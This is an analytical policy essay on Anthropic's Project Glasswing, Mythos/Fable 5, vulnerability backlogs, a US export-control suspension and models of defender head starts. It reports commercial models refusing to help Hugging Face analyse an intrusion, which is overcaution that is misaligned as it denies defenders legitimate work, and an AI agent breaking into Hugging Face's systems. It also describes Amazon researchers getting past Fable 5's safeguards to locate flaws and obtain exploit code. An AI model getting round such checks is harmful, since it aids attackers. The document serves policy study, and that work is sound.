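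The 217 is also too low. It counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every finding the company has reported or plans to report. Until the disclosure deadline passes, an entry shows little more than a digital fingerprint computed from the flaw's description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the company has not changed it. The dashboard's 629, by contrast, includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 over about the same period.

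Garrity had already complained in September that the two counts did not match, which is a fair criticism of Anthropic's record-keeping. But he was probably wrong about the duplicates. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, and he took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of its own. It lists flaws already known elsewhere as "withdrawn", a group of 419 that also includes retracted and re-entered findings.

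His claim about severity was better supported. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's November figures look much better, with Claude and the outside firms giving the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But those figures cover findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, and it prioritizes serious ones, so findings that the firms had downgraded are probably underrepresented. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but their ratings are probably the better guide to danger because they know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

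VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them. One was a flaw in Ghost, a publishing system, that let people read the database without logging in. Garrity concluded that the evidence did not support the talk of danger. But attackers would also have used few of the flaws if maintainers had patched the dangerous ones in time, so the low number could mean either that the patching worked or that the danger was exaggerated. The 0.5% leaves out flaws that partners found in their own products and published under their own names.

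Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, says he spent hours in May on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and assessed 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. Curl is an extreme case, because people have searched it for flaws for decades and AI tools had recently checked it too. But a programme for critical infrastructure also has to work on heavily used, heavily audited software.

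### Could public models have found the same flaws?

If public models can find the flaws Mythos found, restricting Mythos gave defenders less of a head start than the totals suggest. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models.

Public models do find serious flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries before its release in February, with little or no prompting. Live in the Future reports that other AI tools led to hundreds of fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before Mythos examined it. But these results do not show that the same models would have found the flaws Mythos found.

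The most direct way to test whether a public model can match Mythos is to give it the same code. But a tester who already knows where the flaw is may show the model only the relevant function, a small named piece of the program, and ask whether anything is wrong with it. This is much easier than searching the whole program. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions and one serious flaw, and a model correctly flags a flawed function 95% of the time but also flags 2% of sound ones. If it is shown only the flawed function, it will almost certainly look as good as Mythos. If it has to check the whole program, it will also raise about 400 false alarms. If an expert needs an hour to check each one, reaching the real flaw could take ten weeks.

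A fair test would run both models on the whole program with the same budget and no hints, and would count false alarms. It would also use code from before the patch and keep the models offline. Otherwise a model might look up a flaw that Anthropic had already published, or remember it from training.

Still, giving a model a hint is sometimes fair. Someone with a cheap model can point it at every function in turn and use a second round of checks to discard false alarms. An attacker can also learn where to look by comparing a patch with the old version of the program. A public model that succeeds with a hint is therefore already a threat to people who patch slowly, whether or not it could have found the flaw first.

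Independent discoveries are better evidence because nobody told the finders where to look. VulnCheck wrote in June that the security firm AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. By September Garrity had counted 18 published findings that already had patches when Anthropic reported them. People may have found some of those without AI, or removed them by accident while changing the code. But the chance of rediscovery is clearly not negligible for these flaws, though Rescorla could barely detect it in the data of 2004. Long delays in reporting them are therefore more harmful.

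Mozilla's experience is the best evidence on the other side, since Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws in its code as Opus 4.6 had. Mythos Preview was also much better at writing exploits in the tests described earlier, and a public model that can find a flaw may still be unable to turn it into an attack. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but believes they miss the most sophisticated ones. The restriction therefore probably kept attackers from writing exploits easily and from finding some of the hardest flaws, though they could already pay for ordinary bug-hunting elsewhere.

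### Repair as the bottleneck

Anthropic said in May that progress on security was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than by finding them. Its own figures support this. The number of reports sent to maintainers more than tripled between late May and early November, but maintainers released about 3.4 patches a day until late August and about 3.1 a day after that.

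The number of reported flaws without a patch therefore grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the autumn pace, maintainers would need roughly four years to work through them, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is smaller, since some reports are wrong or unimportant, and more patches for recent reports may be on the way. If only half of the reports deserve a fix, the work would still take about two years.

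Reports also queue before they reach maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives a total of over 29,000 candidate flaws in early October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November the reviewers had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through the reviewed route. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. Anyone who stole that list would have a large supply of unpatched flaws without needing a model.

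Anthropic responded with a free scanning service that sends open-source projects that join reports straight from the model, without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It removes a delay for those projects, but for others, faster reporting would only move the backlog from Anthropic to volunteers, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts since 26 October, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can read those posts too, so the volume of reports has ended coordinated disclosure for lesser flaws in curl.

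Organisations fix vulnerabilities much faster when they search their own code. Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model that was weaker at security work than Mythos Preview, helped to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Anthropic's programme by November. Anthropic says this is because the customers were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes similar repairs throughout the company's internal systems, though "issues" may include bad settings, and some may have been found without AI.

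Careful checking seems to help as well. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with a demonstration that the maintainer could reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is tiny and self-reported, but it suggests maintainers will act on reports when there are few of them and each is easy to confirm.

A made-up example shows how much the slowest step matters. Suppose defenders with early access find 90% of the flaws that attackers would later find with a similar model. They report 80% of those, maintainers patch 25% of the reported ones, and 60% of machines get each patch before the attackers arrive. The head start removes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6, or about 11%, of the attackers' opportunities. A model that found every flaw would raise this to 12%, while doubling the share of flaws patched would raise it to 22%.

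Getting patches installed may be just as big a problem. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have patched it, but as with Heartbleed, the owners of many devices probably have to wait for manufacturers to pass the fix on. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed, and does not try to count installations.

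In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Anthropic also plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days from January 2027. The shorter period may get companies with paid staff to patch faster, but volunteers with hundreds of reports waiting cannot respond in the same way. If they keep patching at their 2026 pace, Anthropic will have to either extend many of the deadlines or publish details of unfixed flaws.

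Mozilla used early access to make its users safer within a few weeks. In most of the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, finding flaws early had not yet improved safety by November.

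## General release and government intervention, June and July 2026

Anthropic sold a model of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview to the public before open-source maintainers had caught up. On 9 June 2026, 63 days after Project Glasswing began, it offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to people who already had Mythos Preview. Three days later, a US government directive led the company to take both models offline.

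### One model in two configurations

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous requests. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, or most requests about biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the older model.

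That average is a poor guide to security work. A programmer building a shopping site might never trigger the classifiers, while a hospital's security engineer would trigger them all the time, because the classifiers also cover work that may well be defensive, such as searching for vulnerabilities. In April, Anthropic had planned to let the public use its strong general models to find vulnerabilities, so Fable 5 was stricter than that plan.

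Splitting the model this way removes most of what a developer loses by being cautious. Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview from the general market to keep criminals from using it to write exploits. With two configurations, it could sell to that market and still give vetted defenders the full model. The invented figures from the first section show how much this changes. Suppose the safeguards prevent 90% of the extra harm from general release but annoy some customers, which costs the developer 5 in profit. As before, χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears.

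| Policy | Profit | Harm | Score at χ = 0.3 | Score at χ = 0.5 | Score at χ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General release without the new safeguards | 100 | 200 | 40 | 0 | −100 |
| Restricted access only | 30 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Two configurations | 95 | 38 | 84 | 76 | 57 |

The reckless developer and the careful one used to make different choices and now make the same one, but they would accept very different safeguards. A developer that bears all the harm prefers two configurations to restriction only if the safeguards stop at least 64% of the extra harm, while one that bears half the harm requires only 28%. The main decision is now how good the safeguards must be before release, rather than whether to release the model, and the developer makes that decision itself.

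Once the model is split, defenders' demand matters less to the general release. It affects who gets Mythos 5, but Fable 5 would have been worth launching without any security customers. The prices fit this, since Anthropic charged the same for both versions, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with nothing extra for removing the safeguards. The code search that cost $37,500 with Mythos Preview would cost $15,000 with Mythos 5. Anthropic seems to have worried more about demand from ordinary customers. It expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks, until it had enough computing capacity.

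### How ready the safeguards were

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model like this. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. In a programme that paid for successful attacks, outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, which is the least reassuring result because criminals have more time.

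Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A company with no commercial deadline could have spent another two months making the safeguards more precise.

Anthropic did give up some revenue for caution, though. It began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. The company said the change carried real costs with customers. It applied the rule to Mythos 5 as well, so vetted defenders could not negotiate an exemption.

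### The withdrawal

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models online.

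The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the directive, and according to Anthropic the letter gave no details of the security concern. Most of what outsiders know about the reason for the directive therefore comes from Anthropic, which objected to it.

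According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it point out software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had left out this detail, which is the one most likely to have alarmed an official.

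Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from this technique, because attackers could have used any of the other models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but its position had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

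Part of the confusion came from how Anthropic had designed the safeguards. It deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that a small bypass will allow harmless work before it allows anything dangerous. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than before. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had bypassed only this margin. But an official who hears that someone has made the model do forbidden cyber work three days after launch cannot easily tell whether that work was in the margin or was actually dangerous.

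Anthropic's own warning to officials in April strengthens their case. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in it. Given that warning, a pause of a few days to find out how far the bypass went would have been reasonable. A pause of more than two weeks, with no public explanation, is much harder to defend when it was over something Anthropic says it could reproduce on its smallest model.

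### Who got back in first

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version designed for the public, stayed offline longer.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–12 June | Everyone | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Not yet released |
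| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | A small group of US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| From 1 July | Everyone, with an extra classifier | US group restored; Anthropic negotiating for other partners | Limited until the government approved a broad launch, reported on 8 July |

This sequence makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than they trusted safeguards. The same reasoning led Anthropic to start Glasswing, so the argument for giving defenders access first probably shaped the government's decision as well as the developer's. There are also more practical explanations. A few dozen US organisations can show that their staff are American, but hundreds of millions of users cannot prove their nationality, and Fable 5 needed a new classifier before it could return.

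The defensive argument also had not yet restored access for Glasswing's international partners. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on readmitting them. A British bank is as useful a target as an American one, but the government had used a power that treats people differently by nationality.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although Anthropic had said the technique was harmless. It also made the product worse for programmers by flagging more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the old ones had not been the main problem.

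Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. That measure is sensible because it accounts for whether attackers already have a substitute, though Anthropic also had a reason to favor it, having just lost its best product over such a technique.

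### OpenAI's limited start

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It showed its plans to the government beforehand, and was asked to begin with a small group. Sam Altman told customers this was "bad news". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer.

OpenAI said that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test while writing about a third as many tokens. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The model did not reach OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber risk.

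OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making such approval "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. The company accepted the limit because it thought this was the surest way to a broad launch within weeks. Defensive need was a convenient argument for OpenAI, which also wanted to sell the model to everyone else, but it was still a fair one. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 approved customers, so outsiders could not tell how many of them defended anything important.

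### A voluntary framework

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, Trump signed an executive order with a plan for dealing with such models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber skill. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

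Press reports described the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order places them before trusted partners get the model. Suppose a developer expects attackers to have a comparable model in 90 days. If the government takes the first 30, defenders have 60 left to find and patch flaws. The government's testing therefore reduces the time for repairs, unless its own agencies start them during that month.

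Other parts of the order address problems that Glasswing had left open. Federal agencies were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, so that several companies do not report the same bug to one volunteer. These measures are closer to what slow organisations need than adding another 150 Glasswing partners would be. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

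The government also uses these models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. A developer negotiating over a release therefore faces officials who can block the model, while others in government want to use it.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had explained the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. A developer can decline to take part, but after 12 June it knows what the government can do to a model that officials dislike. Conner thinks these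 steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether participating developers could share models with foreign governments.

People with different politics reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) notes that its author predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the testing would not stay voluntary. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got a model: "No law. No process. No oversight."

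Conner's conclusion is persuasive, but the system is in one respect worse for developers than licensing. A licence protects the company that holds it, whereas Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch and this did not protect the model. Anthropic's cooperation also weakens Conner's suggestion that the administration was punishing companies for failing to comply with its requests. The administration may have been retaliating for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, as Conner suspects, or it may have panicked over the Amazon report. Outsiders cannot tell because the directive is unpublished, and Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly.

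A secret test of the model also doesn't account for who can use it and what its classifiers block. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical skills but very different risks because they differ in these two ways. Tech Policy Press argues that a threshold should only be a first screen, followed by a review of how the developer intends to release the model.

### The case against the ban

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe draws on a long career in security to argue that defenders gain more from these models than attackers do. Companies hire testers to break into their networks, and in Saxe's experience the testers succeed alarmingly often. Saxe concludes that attackers were never short of ways in. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding them back, AI should already have caused a burst of break-ins, and enough would have come to light for people to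 notice. Defenders are short of labour, which a hundred AI agents for every human engineer could supply.

Someone still has to build the systems that let a raw model make repairs reliably. Saxe thinks this will take thousands of company security teams, students and hobbyists experimenting, as academics once did with fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs until it breaks). People raised the same fears about strong encryption in the 1990s and later about Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. Saxe writes that those who argued that defenders benefit won both debates because they were right.

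The lack of a surge in break-ins in spring 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could freely use the best exploit-writing model, because that model was restricted until June and its nearest rivals had safeguards. Also, if attackers can already get into most networks, the number of attacks depends on how many skilled people have time to carry them out. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that limit.

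The point about building tools is much stronger, and it fits the experience with the Glasswing reports, where repair was the slow step. Saxe's objection applies both to the ban and to passing security questions to a weaker model, which Fable 5 did before the ban and did more often after it. A student who wanted to build an automatic patching tool on Anthropic's best model was therefore no better off on 1 July than on 30 June.

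### Incentives when a government can overrule them

If losing Fable 5 to the ban for 19 days cost Anthropic 5% of its sales over that period, which is only a guess, the company lost about $120 million at its May run-rate. On the generous estimate used earlier, 200 restricted partners would have paid less than half of that over the same 19 days. The risk of another ban is therefore a bigger financial consideration than what security customers pay for restricted access.

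It also explains why OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a developer 40. The chance of one is 25% if the developer launches without asking, and 5% if it accepts a short preview that costs 3 in delayed sales. The expected cost is 10 for launching without asking and 5 for the preview (3 plus 5% of 40), so the developer accepts the preview. This calculation doesn't include harm to the public, so a developer convinced that its model was harmless would make the same choice.

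Government intervention can correct for developers bearing only part of the harm they cause, provided that officials judge the harm well. If officials judge it badly, developers work on whatever alarms them. Anthropic's new classifier and its promise of early access, staff and computing power for government testers both look like examples of this, although such testing may well prove useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI still pursued general release for ordinary commercial reasons after the government intervened. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 in 19 days, and OpenAI had approval for a broad launch less than two weeks after its preview began. Both companies accepted conditions so that they could sell widely, and neither settled for a small programme for defenders. The government delayed general release by weeks, and tighter controls came later in the year.

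Afterwards, Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process that applies equally to every developer, while OpenAI asked for a repeatable procedure. Either would reduce the uncertainty that Axios' *AI+ Government* blamed on case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Developers could then build their safeguards to meet known rules instead of guessing what would worry officials next.

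Neither would bind developers abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American releases could slow US firms and help Chinese rivals. Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout June and could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

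## When a head start is worth its cost: the models of July and August 2026

In July and August 2026, researchers published formal models of when a head start for defenders justifies delaying wider release. Landolt and colleagues calculate how long a developer should wait while defenders and attackers compete to reach the same flaws first. Commey calculates how likely defenders are to finish in time. The economist Joshua Gans studies what would make a defender use the time well.

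### A race with a delayed start

In the game that Landolt and colleagues describe, the developer moves first by choosing a window W, the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero means releasing to both sides at once, and an embargo leaves both sides with the previous model. The attacker and defender then play for 48 weeks. Each takes one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which model that side has.

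The defender has more steps to complete than the attacker, and the attacker can also work backwards from a published patch. Users install a patch at a steady pace until everyone has it nine weeks after it ships, based on an industry average of 63 days. A finished exploit does one unit of damage each week if nobody has the patch, and less as users install it.

The developer's payoff is

U = u − cW

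where u is the defender's welfare and c is what each week of delay costs the developer. Welfare here is a negative number, because it consists of the damage done plus a small cost for each step the defender takes. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, which gives the best play for each side in every situation, and then compare all the possible windows.

Giving both sides a better model does little for the defender. When both move from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. The average time each side needs helps explain this. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives these approximate times for a single flaw:

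| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks until the exploit is ready | Weeks until the patch ships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 12 | 10 |

Better models speed up both sides, but they speed up the attacker more, who now finishes three weeks before the defender instead of four weeks after. Users still take nine weeks to install the patch. In the last row, the head start keeps the attacker on the older model, so the patch is out and some users have installed it by the time the exploit is ready.

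With the attacker held back this way, welfare rises to −9.47. But each week of waiting lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05 in the main calculation, so the developer eventually prefers to release. For two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, it improves welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. This welfare gain is more than nine-tenths of the 3.75 that the defender gains when the attacker stays a generation behind, so there is little reason to wait longer.

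For one flaw, the best window is only 12 weeks. The defender takes one step a week, so two flaws take about twice as long to fix. Landolt and colleagues model at most three flaws, because the number of possible situations grows too fast to compute. Real defenders face thousands of flaws but can work on many at once, so Anthropic cannot use the model to judge whether its 63 days between Project Glasswing and Claude Fable 5 were too few. Landolt and colleagues treat the 168 days as approximate.

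### Estimated skills and an assumed cost

The weekly success rates in this game are estimates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from test results and developers' documents. The simulated panel put the weekly chance of writing an exploit at 0.04 with GPT-4o and 0.26 with Mythos Preview, more than six times as high. The chance of writing a patch rose from 0.09 to 0.31, about three and a half times as high. That difference probably explains much of the rise in attacks under equal access. If AI has really helped patch writers as much as exploit writers, equal access is better for defenders than it appears in the game.

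Landolt and colleagues also drew 150 random sets of rates for each new model, using the spread of the panel's answers. A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and in 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The draws account for disagreement among the five simulated experts but not for a mistake they all share, which is a real risk when one model simulates all five.

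*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) takes a more direct approach by having AI agents attack and repair the same vulnerabilities, including some that were not yet public, and comparing how often they succeed. Such measurements could replace the panel's guesses, though someone would still have to convert success rates in tests into a weekly rate.

The cost of delay is also an assumption. Its value of 0.05 means that a week's delay costs the developer a twentieth of the damage one fully exposed flaw does in a week. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this cost, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. The model therefore gives the best response to an assumed incentive to release, without measuring how strong that incentive is for Anthropic or OpenAI.

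The developer's payoff in the model also counts all of the defender's welfare, as if χ, the share of harm that the developer bears, were 1. A 24-week window costs the developer 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 and improves welfare by 3.48. A developer that bears only part of the harm gains 3.48χ, so it prefers this window to immediate release only if χ is above 0.34. A developer with χ at 0.3 would choose a shorter window or none. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's own choice can fall short of what is best for society.

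In this model, demand from defenders affects c, the cost of delay. If early partners' payments replaced 40% of the income lost by waiting, c would fall from 0.05 to 0.03 and the threshold for χ from 0.34 to 0.21. The developer with χ at 0.3 would then accept the 24-week window. Defenders who pay for early access could therefore lead a developer to restrict a model for longer. In spring 2026 Anthropic's partners were mostly using free credits, so this effect can only have been small.

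### Will defenders finish in time?

Unlike Commey, the Landolt game assumes that attackers cannot get anything as good as the new model until its developer releases it. This is generous, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 little more than two weeks after Glasswing began.

Let μ be the yearly rate at which a selected defender finishes deploying protection, and λ the yearly rate at which a capable attacker finds a substitute. Commey assumes these rates stay constant, so the defender needs 1/μ years on average and the attacker 1/λ. The developer releases the model publicly after τ years. The head start works if the defender finishes before the attacker finds a substitute and before the public release.

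The chance that the defender finishes in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the attacker still has no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, multiplying them and adding up over every moment before the public release gives

P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if there is never a public release. The second is the chance that at least one of them has finished by the release date.

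In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. With a window of half a year, the first factor is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 1 − e^(−1.725), or 0.82. Multiplying them gives a probability of about 0.60 that the head start works.

| Case | μ | λ | Window τ, in years | Chance that the head start works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
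| Baseline rates | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Window twice as long | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Defenders twice as fast | 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Window of 63 days | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Slow defenders, fast attackers | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |

In the last case, which is Commey's own, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. Even a window that never ended would leave defenders with about a 0.11 chance of finishing first. A developer could therefore truthfully announce a year of exclusive access for defenders and still protect hardly anyone.

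Making defenders twice as fast helps more than doubling the length of the head start, and it doesn't reduce the developer's sales. Paying people to check and install patches may therefore be a better use of money than restricting access for several more months.

The 63-day window runs from Glasswing to Fable 5. The formula assumes that public release gives attackers all of a model's capabilities, but Fable 5 had safeguards, so the real head start may have lasted longer. Commey chose the rates for illustration.

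Assuming a constant rate also overstates the benefit of short windows. At μ = 2.5, almost 5% of defenders finish in the first week, when most organisations would still be testing the patch.

Treating attackers and defenders as independent is another simplification, because a finished patch can help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Landolt and colleagues include this danger. When there are two flaws and users install patches slowly, their attacker relies on published patches for up to 54% of its exploits. The share falls to zero once users install patches within about two weeks.

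Commey advises developers to tie wider release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. If the milestones include installing the patches, this approach deals with part of the problem.

### Whom restriction delays

Restricting a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, train its own model on the restricted model's answers, or use a rival model from a foreign developer. A small hospital cannot legally do most of these things and might not be able to do the rest.

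In Commey's model, restriction gives capable attackers more time with the capability than ordinary defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. The baseline rates for finding one are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 a year for defenders outside the restricted programme. After a year of restriction, 61% of those attackers and 50% of those defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the AI model at the start would have given the capability to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders by then.

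Early release can also add a larger share of attackers than of defenders. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, it would add 82% of the attackers and only 22% of the defenders, because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway.

Faster attackers are not enough reason to release a model, which may be much more useful for attack than for defence. A public release also gives casual criminals nearly all of the capability, since they have almost no chance of finding a substitute. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. This is fair for the most capable attackers, but it leaves out casual ones, against whom restrictions work best.

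Safeguards can delay a defender even when the model is on general release. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own internal tests, in which it had reduced the safeguards. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

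So the attacking agent faced fewer safeguards than the people investigating it. Hugging Face found a substitute quickly because it knows open-weight models better than almost anyone, but a hospital under attack would probably have taken much longer. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get permission to override them.

Commey also ranks four policies by their total value to society. At the baseline, the best is to give defenders a 1.72-year head start and then release open weights with safeguards. This scores −1.067, slightly better than publishing those weights immediately, at −1.112. Keeping the model under controlled access scores −1.459.

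Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards come out best in 43.6%, the window in 31.3% and controlled access in 18.3%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the odds that each option is best. The share for controlled access rises to 32.3% with a wider range of assumptions and falls to 7.7% with a narrower one.

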